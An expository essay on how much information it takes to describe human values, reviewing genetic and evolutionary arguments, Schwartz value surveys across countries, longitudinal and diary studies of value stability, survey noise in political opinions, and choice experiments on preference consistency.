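One genetic study supports the idea that inherited differences are fairly simple to describe. Psychologists often arrange ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, found that a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, correlated with giving some values higher priority and others lower, in a smooth wave around the circle. Two numbers, the wave's height and the position of its peak, would describe most of the shift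 across all ten values. However, the questionnaire gives each person only ten scores, so it could not detect a difference that takes thousands of bits to describe.

### Differences that selection preserves

Tooby and Cosmides thought that most inherited psychological differences were by-products or noise with little effect on survival or reproduction. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a later review, rejects this explanation for personality because personality does affect both. It also considers the possibility that harmful mutations arise faster than selection can remove them. Each person has around 70 new mutations, and thousands of genes influence mental traits, each very slightly. The resulting differences would still be shallow, because a description of someone's values needs to include only their temper, not the thousands of genes that may affect it.

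Selection could also maintain several personality types, which would be a bigger challenge to the argument. If almost everyone in a village farms, the only baker does well, but a tenth baker may not. Similarly, a personality type might succeed because it is rare, and selection would then keep it from dying out or taking over. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this can happen, but they ask for evidence that a type's traits work together as a strategy and that its advantage shrinks as it becomes common. In 1990 they knew of no human personality trait that met this standard. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a population in Paraguay, cites newer evidence that rare genetic variants may explain most genetic effects on personality, which fits the mutation account better.

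The rule about recombination has exceptions in other animals. Male ruffs, a wading bird, come in three types. Independents are aggressive and defend a display court, Satellites join them in courtship displays, and Faeders look like females. *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* reports that a flipped stretch of one chromosome, containing up to 125 genes, determines the type. Recombination rarely separates the genes inside such a stretch, so they can be inherited as a set. In a passage mainly about humans, Tooby and Cosmides had written that linkage between even 20 cooperating genes was "simply not observed". The ruff doesn't show that humans have anything similar. Even if they did, a description of the species would only have to cover each type once, and specifying which of three types a person belongs to would take less than two bits.

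### What people learn

Culture is a much bigger gap in the argument, because recombination doesn't break up what people learn. A girl with a Finnish mother and a Japanese father can learn both languages whole, not just a random half of each. She can adopt a religion with thousands of interlocking rules that nobody in the next country follows. When a commenter asked whether the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* also applied to ideas, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky conceded that it doesn't, because people can change many parts of a design at once.

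Tooby and Cosmides expect the most variety in matters that had little effect on reproduction in the distant past, and give preferences for hat colours and beliefs about gods as examples. Religious beliefs can still determine whom people marry and what they would die for. Twin studies provide little evidence about this kind of difference. The families Kandler and colleagues recruited all lived in two German states, so the results can't show how much values differ between people raised in different societies.

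Defenders reply that learning depends on innate machinery. Suppose girls learn how to behave by watching their parents. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a girl must then have some way of noticing what each parent does more often, and something must make her copy her mother rather than her father. If she learned those procedures, she needed earlier ones to learn them with, and the chain has to end in something innate. That machinery also limits what experience can do. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but no diet turns her into a dog. On this view, people in different cultures have the same learning system but different experiences.

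This is a good argument for a shared core, but it puts no limit on what each person or culture adds. Roughly,

K(person) ≤ K(shared learning system) + K(inherited settings) + K(experiences that shaped the person's values) + c.

The reply concerns the first term, but the last term could be far larger, depending on how learning works. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a violent childhood may prepare someone for a violent society by lowering the threshold for aggression. If most moral learning is like that, experience sets a few parameters and adds little to the description. If it is more like learning a language or a body of religious law, experience adds a great deal, though members of the same culture share most of what it adds.

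Culture is also more likely than genes to shift humanity's average values. Tooby and Cosmides cite an estimate that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, whereas millions of people can share a cultural deviation.

### Shared drives and shared conclusions

People with identical psychological machinery can still want incompatible things. Two mothers may both put their own children first and compete for the last place at a school. Both follow the same short rule with different names filled in, so their conflict adds almost nothing to the length of a description of their values.

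The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others doubt that people would agree even after idealised reflection. A shared psychology might help, because people who feel the same range of emotions can at least understand each other's reasons. But people who reason in the same way can still reach different conclusions if they start from different views. Someone raised to honour her ancestors and someone raised to prize independence could both discard their inconsistent beliefs and still disagree.

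Tooby and Cosmides's own reasoning gives little reason to expect people's values to converge under ideal reflection. They hold that traits vary wherever selection doesn't make them uniform. Selection never acted on the results of ideal reflection, because no ancestor could carry it out. If people's values did converge, it would be a side effect of mental mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

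## Value surveys: how much people differ from each other

Evolutionary arguments make a shared core of values likely but are little help in estimating how much each person or culture adds to it. Psychologists have tried to measure the differences by asking people what matters to them. Many use questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which researchers have tested in about 80 countries. According to this theory, a few numbers can describe most of the differences between people's broad priorities.

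### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of values by the goals they serve and summarized evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. He also claimed that pursuing one value helps with some of the others and hinders the rest. In an example from the European Social Survey (2023), going to church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but hinder hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. He therefore arranged the values in the circle mentioned earlier, with conflicting values on opposite sides. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, which can be merged back into the original ten.

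The European Social Survey uses a short version of the questionnaire. It describes 21 people, each with a particular goal, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Under scoring instructions from GESIS, a German social science institute, three descriptions measure universalism and two measure each of the other values. A value's score is the average of its ratings.

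The table shows the scores of Nadia, an invented respondent, in the order of the circle, so security in the last row is also next to power in the first.

| Value | Goal | Nadia's score | Compared with her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and control over people or resources | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 5.5 | +1.5 |
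| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and nature | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to her | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The last column shows each score minus Nadia's average rating over all 21 descriptions, which is 4. Researchers call this centring. They do it because some people rate everything highly, and because Schwartz holds that behaviour depends on how important a value is relative to the person's other values.

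Her centred scores peak at stimulation and are lowest on the other side of the circle. If the values are evenly spaced, a smooth wave that peaks at stimulation with a height of about 1.3 points matches all ten scores to within half a point. Two numbers, the peak's position and height, therefore describe her priorities fairly well.

Centring also discards information. If Nadia's brother rated every description one point lower than she did, his centred scores would be the same as hers. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that centring removes almost exactly the largest component of the ratings, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance in five samples. Part of this component may reflect real differences between people, not just differences in how they use the rating scale. Among 54,673 Europeans, those with higher average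 ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22), perhaps because values guide some people more than others. Keeping this information would require three numbers for Nadia instead of two.

### The circle inside one person

Researchers originally found the circle by comparing people. Power and universalism are on opposite sides because respondents who rate power unusually high tend to rate universalism unusually low. This pattern across a population doesn't guarantee that any one person's priorities rise and fall smoothly around the circle.

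*Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, 2017) tested this with unfolding, a method that puts people and values on the same map. It places each person as close as possible to the values they rate highly and far from the ones they rate low, without assuming that the values form a circle. The study used five samples: 2,261 people representative of Britain, 151 American adults, two groups of British students (327 and 69) and 75 students in Iran. In every sample the values formed a clear circle, mostly in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well.

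Such a map is a small example of a shared core with individual additions. The positions of the ten values are the same for everyone and take 20 coordinates to record. Each person adds only two more coordinates.

The result depends partly on how researchers turn ratings into distances. They subtract each rating from a fixed number, so that a high rating becomes a short distance. Borg and Bardi warn that if this number is very large, the method produces a circle and a nearly perfect fit whatever the respondents answered. They used the top of the rating scale as the fixed number and left the ratings uncentred. The circle still appeared, but the map needed three dimensions, and the third mostly reflected each person's average rating.

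In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) used the circle to predict the rest of a person's ranking from their top value. For someone like Nadia, who puts stimulation first, hedonism and self-direction should come next, followed by achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, and finally tradition, conformity and security. Only 48 of the 362,880 possible rankings of the nine values below stimulation fit this pattern.

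People match such patterns only roughly. Witte and colleagues assign a person to a pattern if their ratings correlate with it at 0.5 or higher. At that threshold, the pattern accounts for a quarter of the variation in the person's ratings. The rest could reflect careless answers or priorities that the circle leaves out.

### Countries where the circle fits badly

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) ran a stricter test in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* because they were concerned that earlier studies had often judged the circle by eye, using a mapping method biased towards finding one. They collected 318 correlation tables for the ten values, based on 251,239 people in 65 countries, and grouped tables with similar patterns into eight clusters. Only three clusters fitted the circle well and were close enough to the predicted order.

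In some countries the circle is closer to a line. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) analysed European Social Survey data from 33 countries and split the variation in answers into three parts: a general tendency to agree, a contrast between personal and social goals, and a contrast between growth and protection. The last contrast separates people who stress, for example, being open-minded from those who stress protecting their image. It accounted for 22% of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, and it was generally weaker in less developed countries (its strength had a correlation of 0.76 with an index of development).

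Respondents in the samples where this contrast nearly disappeared, including those from Turkey and Ukraine, also had the strongest tendency to agree with everything. That tendency accounted for 32% of the variance in Turkey in 2008, compared with 12% in Belgium in 2006. The questionnaire may therefore have recorded less about the Turkish respondents, so the weaker contrast doesn't establish that people in Turkey or Ukraine differ in fewer ways and take less information to describe.

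### How much country and language explain

Surveys suggest that people's values differ mostly within countries rather than between them. A list of everyone's values would therefore probably be only slightly shorter if it described each country once and then recorded how each person differs from that description.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of data, each with a different measure of values:

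- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries
- 84,887 people from representative samples in 62 countries

Researchers found more agreement than disagreement between countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere rated values related to autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people share within a culture but not across cultures.

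In *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* (2016), Ng, Woo and colleagues analysed the answers of 144,857 workers from 31 language groups. Language group explained 7% to 17% of the variance, depending on the value. To judge whether that is a lot, they compared it with personality, which few people think culture determines. Language group explained 3% to 12% of the variance in personality traits, and the difference between values and personality was not significant.

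If scores follow a bell curve, knowing a person's group shortens the description of their score on one value by about 0.05 bits when group explains 7% of the variance, and by about 0.13 bits when it explains 17%. Knowing a person's language group would save at most about 1.3 bits across all ten values. Other groups may be more informative. *Study finds nationality is not a good indicator of work-related cultural values* (Shipman, 2016) describes research in which occupation was a more reliable guide than nationality to people's work values.

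A survey of ten broad values may also miss the topics on which countries differ most. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) compared answers to 243 questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country explained an average of 31% of the variance on questions about sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. Even on sexuality and religion, answers varied more within countries than between them.

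Measurement error makes all these country shares too low, because a careless answer counts as a difference between people in the same country. If half the variance in a score were random error, a country share of 10% would rise to 20% once that error was removed.

### A ranking most countries share

On average, people in different countries also agree on which values matter most. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared average ratings from adults in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 students in 54. In all three groups, benevolence came first, closely followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last. Security, conformity and achievement were in the middle. In 83% of samples, the average ratings correlated at least 0.80 with this common pattern.

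The main exceptions were Black African samples, in which the average teacher or student rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. These samples resembled each other closely, with average correlations above 0.9, so they seem to share an alternative ranking. Students in Fiji and the Philippines had a similar ranking. Some of these samples, including ones from Nigeria and Uganda, also gave less reliable data, which may explain part of the difference.

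Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the ranking depended on their choice of questions. They randomly split the questions for each value into two halves and compared the results, repeating this 20 times. The average correlation between the halves was 0.82, so other questions of the same sort would probably have produced a similar ranking. They suggest that the ranking reflects what groups need to survive. Families and small groups need loyal and helpful people. Societies also need people who solve problems and work hard, and an obsession with power makes cooperation harder.

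This common ranking is good evidence that humanity's average values have a simple outline at this level of detail, since the order of ten values takes only about 22 bits to record. We can infer much less about individuals from the ranking, because an average can look orderly even when people disagree. Witte and colleagues object to treating the average person as the embodiment of a culture, because doing so assumes that its members have similar priorities.

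The rankings predicted by the circle of values show how badly an average can misrepresent a group. Suppose half a village puts stimulation first, half puts conformity first, and each half ranks the other values as the circle predicts. The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Across the whole village, every value has an average rank between 5 and 6.25, so all ten seem about equally important, although nobody in the village ranks them that way.

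### Moral foundations

The moral foundations questionnaire covers right and wrong instead of goals in life. The original version measures five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, such as whether someone suffered, and how much they agree with various moral statements.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported in 2009 that American liberals gave much more weight to care and fairness than to the other three concerns, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly. A person's politics therefore predicts some of their moral priorities. Palikot and colleagues note that purity seems to vary most between cultures, which fits their finding that countries differ greatly on sexuality and religion.

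In 2023, Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire based on data from 25 populations. They replaced fairness with equality, which means treating everyone the same, and proportionality, which means rewarding people according to what they contribute. If one colleague wants to split a bonus equally and another wants to give most of it to whoever made the most sales, both could say that fairness is extremely important to them, and a single fairness score might not reveal that they disagree.

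Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe people's answers. Some support five or more, while others prefer two broad ones, concern for individuals and concern for holding groups together. Two dimensions are easier to work with, but they can't distinguish someone who cares mainly about loyalty from someone who cares mainly about purity.

### What two dimensions leave out

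A person's values can be complex even if two or three numbers capture most of the variation in answers to a questionnaire. Similarly, height and weight capture much of the variation in the size of human bodies, but they aren't enough information to build one.

The questionnaire can reveal only a limited amount of complexity. Its 21 questions, with six possible answers each, can record at most about 54 bits about a person. Schwartz's longer survey, with 57 questions and nine possible answers each, can record about 181. Neither survey could distinguish someone whose values take 200 bits to describe from someone whose values take a million.

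The surveys also cover only the values researchers chose to ask about. To check whether the list was complete, Schwartz and Bardi invited researchers in 18 countries to add as many as six values important in their culture. The additions correlated with values already on the list and revealed no missing type. In *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) found the same circle with a questionnaire built from Estonian words for values. These results make it less likely that the circle is a product of Schwartz's list. But a new value can correlate with an old one and still differ from it in important ways. For example, people who care about animals may also tend to care about the poor, but an AI that knew only about their concern for the poor could still treat animals terribly.

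Surveys also reveal very little about the values everyone shares. If all respondents think that a friendship with a real person is better than a convincing imitation, their answers don't vary, so this preference can't show up as a dimension of difference. Yudkowsky thinks details like this make human values hard to write down. The circle gives evidence about how people differ at a coarse level, but almost none about how long a description of their shared values would be, so that description could be very long.

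People may also mean different things by the same word. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar values are in meaning. In one study, 109 students each compared all 120 pairs of 16 values. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle, so people seem to have a roughly similar understanding of how values relate to each other.

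People can still associate values in personal ways. Coelho and colleagues point out that wealth normally belongs with self-interest, but a doctor who has earned money by saving lives may associate it with helping people. They also cite earlier research in which how similar two values were in meaning only weakly predicted how close their importance ratings were (a correlation of −0.26 between similarity and the gap in ratings). Knowing what values mean to someone therefore reveals little about how that person ranks them.

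In 2018, Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and Britain for concrete behaviours that they saw as examples of particular values. Psychologists call these behaviours instantiations. The students' examples often differed, both between countries and within them. But students could usually match a behaviour to the right value even when only students from another country had mentioned it.

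If people needed a separate list of behaviours for each value, two people who both rated freedom at 5.5 could have very different value systems, and each would take a long description. The matching results suggest that people can apply a general idea to cases they would not have thought of themselves. Many of the differences in their examples may therefore come from their circumstances, and one rule could cover them. But the students were choosing which value a behaviour fitted, which is easier than agreeing on whether the behaviour is right. Two people can agree that a protest expresses freedom and still disagree about whether the police should let it block a hospital.

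The circle also describes general priorities. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) argue in *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* that this is a simplification, because values can be structured differently when researchers look at what matters to a person at a given moment.

Ratings also don't show exactly how someone trades one value for another. Nadia's scores show that self-direction matters more to her than security. They don't show whether she would give up a permanent job to work for herself, how much extra income would change her mind, or whether having a child would. Another woman with identical scores could answer all three questions differently. A full description of either woman's value system would have to include her answers or a rule that produces them.

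## Repeated surveys and diaries: how much one person varies

Most of these surveys questioned each person only once. If Nadia filled in the same form a year later, some of her scores would change. To separate such shifts from lasting differences between people, researchers have to question the same people several times.

### Eleven years of Dutch answers

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variance in repeated scores that comes from stable differences between people:

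ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The variance between people reflects how widely their long-run averages differ, while the variance within people reflects how far each person's scores scatter around their own average. The ICC would be 1 if people differed from each other but always repeated their own answers, and 0 if they all had the same average and their scores varied only from one occasion to the next.

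Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, calculated ICCs for 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Each person rated the importance of 34 guiding principles, such as "a world at peace", up to eight times between 2008 and 2019 (3.1 times on average). The researchers used some of the principles to score seven of Schwartz's values, and centred the scores as in Nadia's table.

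| Value | Number of items | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 3 | 0.587 |
| Self-direction | 2 | 0.539 |
| Universalism | 3 | 0.534 |
| Achievement | 3 | 0.521 |
| Stimulation | 2 | 0.508 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 0.485 |
| Hedonism | 1 | 0.450 |

About half the variance therefore lies within people. Depending on the value, the typical gap between one Dutch adult's scores in two different years is 64% to 74% of the typical gap between two different adults' scores. This ratio is √(1 − ICC).

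This doesn't mean that half of what people care about changes, since values that everyone shares and never loses don't affect the ICC.

The ICC also depends on the number of items, because averaging several answers partly cancels their errors. Hedonism has the lowest ICC, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu conclude that it changes most within people, but they measured it with only one item, "a comfortable life". If all the variation within people on that item were independent noise, averaging three equally good items would raise the ICC from 0.45 to 0.71, well above conformity's. But the number of items can't explain all the differences in the table, since benevolence has the most items and the second-lowest ICC.

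Very little of the variation was steady change. Individual straight-line trends accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variance. Universalism changed fastest on average, rising 0.021 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over 11 years. Most of the variation within people was therefore irregular, and could be noise or real changes that went up and down.

### How much of the movement is noise

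Comparing short and long gaps between surveys helps separate occasion noise from real change in values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier research in which people's value scores correlated at 0.75 on average after six weeks, and at 0.56 after one to two years. Few people's values change much in six weeks, so most of the missing 0.25 is probably occasion noise. The further drop of 0.19 suggests slower change.

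The average Dutch ICC is about 0.52, which leaves 48% of the variance within people. If noise makes up 25% of the total variance, or about half of the variance within people, the remaining 23% is change that lasts longer than a few weeks.

That split is rough, because the figures come from different questionnaires and different people. A questionnaire with more items per value would have less noise. The 0.56 comes from studies that followed people through upheavals such as migration, which may have changed their values unusually fast. A six-week correlation can be too high if respondents remember their earlier answers. An event between the two surveys, such as a burglary, can also cause a real change that looks like noise.

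A large Australian study that did not select people going through upheavals found almost the same stability. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 adults in 2017 and again in 2019. Respondents saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important in each. Across 20 values, the average correlation between the two years was 0.55. Personality traits were more stable, with an average of 0.75.

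Values that matter a lot to someone are generally much more stable than values that matter little, a difference that the average doesn't show. Lake and colleagues used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely the two years' scores match around a particular level of importance. For wealth, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. For concern about animals, the figures were 0.48 and 0.95. Across all 20 values, the average at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for personality traits. Benevolence and security were exceptions, perhaps because everyone faces social pressure to act on these values, regardless of how important they find them.

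Lake and colleagues doubt that the pattern arises because people answer carelessly about things that don't matter to them. Their method gives the least information about values in the middle, which people seldom pick as either most or least important, so noise should have made those values the least stable. But stability mostly rose from the least important values to the most important. They suggest that acting on an important value strengthens it, and that circumstances more easily override a weak one.

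The study began with 7,453 people but lost many of them, and those who stayed were older and cared less about stimulation, achievement and power. If the pattern holds more widely, it makes people easier to describe. A description that records someone's strongest values precisely and the rest roughly would stay accurate for years, and errors about the weak values would matter less to that person.

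### What matters at a given moment

Surveys ask about life in general, but diary studies can record what matters to people during particular activities. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, collected reports of 13,873 acts from 374 people, an average of 37 each. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) describes the procedure. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their general priorities, or value traits. For the next week, an app prompted them seven times a day to report what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and to rate how important nine values were to them during that activity. These momentary ratings are called value states.

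The value states varied more within people than between them. The values' order of importance in these states also differed substantially from their order in the questionnaire. Skimina and her colleagues infer that what matters to someone at a given moment depends more on the situation than on their general priorities. Most of their participants were young women, so the balance might differ in other groups.

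Many of the links between values and situations were unsurprising. Personal security mattered more to people when they were travelling in a vehicle, achievement when they were learning, and pleasure during leisure. People who valued tradition in general took part in religious practice more often, but during the practice, caring for people close to them also became more important. Skimina suggests they may have been praying for loved ones.

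All of this could happen without a person's values changing. A woman who thinks about safety on the motorway and forgets it on the sofa may be following one short rule, which is to care about safety in proportion to the danger.

Some value states also reflect the task more than the person. The states fitted Schwartz's circle only when people had chosen what they were doing. A clerk who reports that obeying rules was important while he filled in a tax form may not care about rules.

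### A variable person with a stable average

Personality psychologists had already found the same combination of variation and stability. A personality state is how talkative, anxious or organised someone is at a given moment. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, more than 900 people reported their states over six days, and differences between people accounted for only 16% to 26% of the variance. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite 18% to 33% from earlier work but found 48% to 58% in their own 72,211 reports from 1,596 German speakers. This share, the ICC, depends on the questions and on the range of situations the diaries capture.

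Even very variable people can have stable averages. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* (Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier findings that the average person varies almost as much over two weeks as people vary from each other, but around a central point that hardly moves from week to week. Averaging should produce this stability. If a state has an ICC of 0.2, a single report reveals little about the person, but the average of 37 reports would correlate at about 0.90 with the average of another 37, provided the ups and downs are independent.

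A single answer can therefore make someone seem far less consistent than they are. Averaging their answers can make them seem more consistent than they are, because it removes their responses to situations along with the noise. For example, if a man is strict with his employees and lenient with his children, his average may be a stable "moderately strict", which doesn't describe him in either setting.

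### Four structures, two of them inside a person

In 2021, Skimina and colleagues distinguished four structures in value scores. A structure can come from comparing people or from comparing one person's scores with each other, and the scores can be value traits or value states. Each structure corresponds to a different question, illustrated here with pleasure and novelty.

| | Value traits | Value states |
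|---|---|---|
| **Between people** | Do people who value pleasure more than others do also value novelty more? | Do people whose activities involve pleasure more than other people's also involve novelty more? |
| **Within a person** | If someone ranks pleasure high among their own values, do they also rank novelty high? | When pleasure matters more to someone than usual, does novelty matter more too? |

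The researchers compared the four structures in samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, some of whom took part more than once. At three points, five to seven weeks apart, participants filled in a questionnaire and then reported their value states for a week. All four structures were stable over time and matched Schwartz's circle to some degree. A single map would therefore roughly describe both how people differ and how one person's value states shift during a day.

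The researchers had to test this, because a pattern across people need not hold within any one person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example about typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. But when any one of them speeds up, that person makes more mistakes, so it would be bad advice to tell a typist to type faster in order to make fewer mistakes.

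Results for a group apply to its members when the process is ergodic, meaning that the same process operates in everyone and its average and variance stay the same over time. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell argue that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions, so psychologists who want to understand individuals have to study how each one varies.

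Fisher and colleagues analyzed six sets of data on mood, symptoms and heart rate. In one, 78 people reported their feelings four times a day for about a month. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure had an average correlation of 0.75 across people, but only 0.47 within individuals. The within-individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.23. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the link between the two feelings does seem to be stronger in some people than in others.

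Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.47 may come from the mix of participants. The sample combined 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people, which raises the correlation across people because patients tend to score high on both symptoms. In four of Fisher and colleagues' nine comparisons, the average correlation within people was close to the one between people. But in all nine, the correlations varied much more from one individual to the next than from one group snapshot to the next.

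The direction of a relationship can also differ between a group and an individual. The review *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that fear and avoidance always went together in the group data, but a few individuals seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

These studies are about feelings, but values could behave the same way. Across a population, people who care more about security care less about novelty. But one woman might want both at once, and book an adventurous holiday only if her sister comes along. Nine values form 36 pairs. If the link within each pair varied freely from person to person, describing each person would take up to 36 extra numbers that a description of the population could not supply. The 2021 results suggest that far fewer are needed, since the circle appeared within people too. But those results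 concern the overall pattern, which can hold for most people and still be wrong for some.

### Opinions that may not exist

Political scientists have argued about noise in survey answers for much longer. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, examined what the same Americans had said about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides. Oddly, on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart.

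Gradual change would not produce that result. If opinions drifted so that answers two years apart correlated at 0.6, the correlation over four years should be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the changes were only noise, it would stay at 0.6 however long the gap. Converse concluded that a minority had a firm opinion on this question and everyone else answered more or less at random, giving what political scientists call non-attitudes. The value surveys do better on this test. Their correlations fell from 0.75 to 0.56 as the gap grew, which noise alone would not cause.

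Other researchers argued that most people do have opinions, but that a single vague question measures them badly. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. The averages were much more stable than the separate answers, and nearly as stable as people's loyalty to a political party. The arithmetic is the same as for diaries. If noise holds the correlation between surveys down to 0.4 for one question, the correlation for the average of ten similar questions would be about 0.87.

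This is strong evidence that people have stable general leanings, but it doesn't fully answer Converse. Someone can consistently favour a smaller government and still have no view about who should own power stations. The average of their answers would look stable even if their answer about power stations was a guess or an opinion they formed when the interviewer asked.

The disagreement between the two sides matters less for description length than it seems to. Someone with no opinion about power stations has no opinion to describe, and a fixed opinion takes only a few bits to describe, even if the person reports it badly.

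Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often changes in people's answers last. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, for which the same Americans were interviewed three times at two-year intervals. Suppose a man opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second. If he has really changed his mind, he should tend to support it in the third as well, rather than return to his old position. Most of the change looked temporary. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour.

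Moral judgments also seem to vary over time. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), whose twin data Haidt criticised, found in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* that people's scores on the moral foundations changed substantially, but that these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes. Moral foundations may shape politics less than the theory implies, or many of the changes in scores may have been noise, which wouldn't affect anyone's politics.

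### Which variation takes more bits

An invented diary can show how much each kind of variation adds to a description of someone's values. Suppose a woman completes 37 reports and rates nine values from 1 to 6 in each. Writing out all her ratings takes about 860 bits. A description of her values can be much shorter, since her nine general priorities take 36 bits if each number takes four.

Noise adds only four bits to the description, to record its typical size, even if she keeps the diary for ten years. Simple lasting changes also add little. Nine steady trends would take another 36 bits. If the birth of a child rearranged her priorities, the description would need a date and nine new numbers.

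Describing how her values change with the situation can take far more bits. Suppose her days consist of work, travel, leisure, family time and worship, and each situation shifts each of her nine values by a separate amount. That makes 45 numbers, or 180 bits, five times as many as her general priorities take. But if these situations shift everyone's values in the same way, those 180 bits belong to the shared core and add nothing to her individual description.

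No diary study of values has yet settled how much of this is shared, but the personality data suggest that some responses are common across people and others are individual. In the study by Bauditz and colleagues, people who felt more strongly that work needed doing tended to be more conscientious during work and less conscientious during relaxation. In daily life, though, statistical models fitted best when they let the link between situations and states differ from person to person. The same was true of most links in a laboratory study, even though its participants, strangers who met online in small groups, followed the same programme.

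Whether a change counts as noise or as a rule also depends on what researchers ask. If the woman cares less about achievement whenever her father is in the room, but the diary has no question about who is present, researchers will count the effect as noise. Noise estimates therefore probably include the effects of some rules that nobody has looked for.

Her rules might also apply to combinations of circumstances. Five activities, five kinds of company and five times of day make 125 combinations. Recording each value separately for each combination would take 1,125 numbers, or 4,500 bits. One general principle might replace nearly all of these numbers, as with safety and danger. A week of 37 reports could cover at most 37 of the combinations, too few to tell whether she follows such a principle or a long list of exceptions.

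## Choice experiments: how consistent one person's preferences are

A diary covers only the situations that come up in someone's week. In a choice experiment, researchers pick the situations, so they can repeat a question exactly or set up choices that would expose a contradiction. Many of these experiments test whether one person's choices fit a single utility function, which gives each option a number for how good it is.

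### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives each option a number, and someone whose choices fit one always takes the available option with the highest number. They can't choose tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, unless the two are tied. They also can't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because tea would then need a higher number than itself.

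A person's preferences can be consistent and still be very complex. If they are inconsistent, no single ranking describes them, and any description has to treat the inconsistency either as noise or as part of how the person chooses.

### Contradictions in how people divide money

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted.

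Suppose in one round a woman can have 100 blue points, 50 red points, or any mix on the straight line between them. She takes 20 blue and 40 red, although she could have had 40 blue and 30 red. In another round the limits are 50 blue and 100 red. She takes 40 blue and 20 red, although she could have had 30 blue and 40 red. If more points are always better, her first choice implies that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red. Her second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

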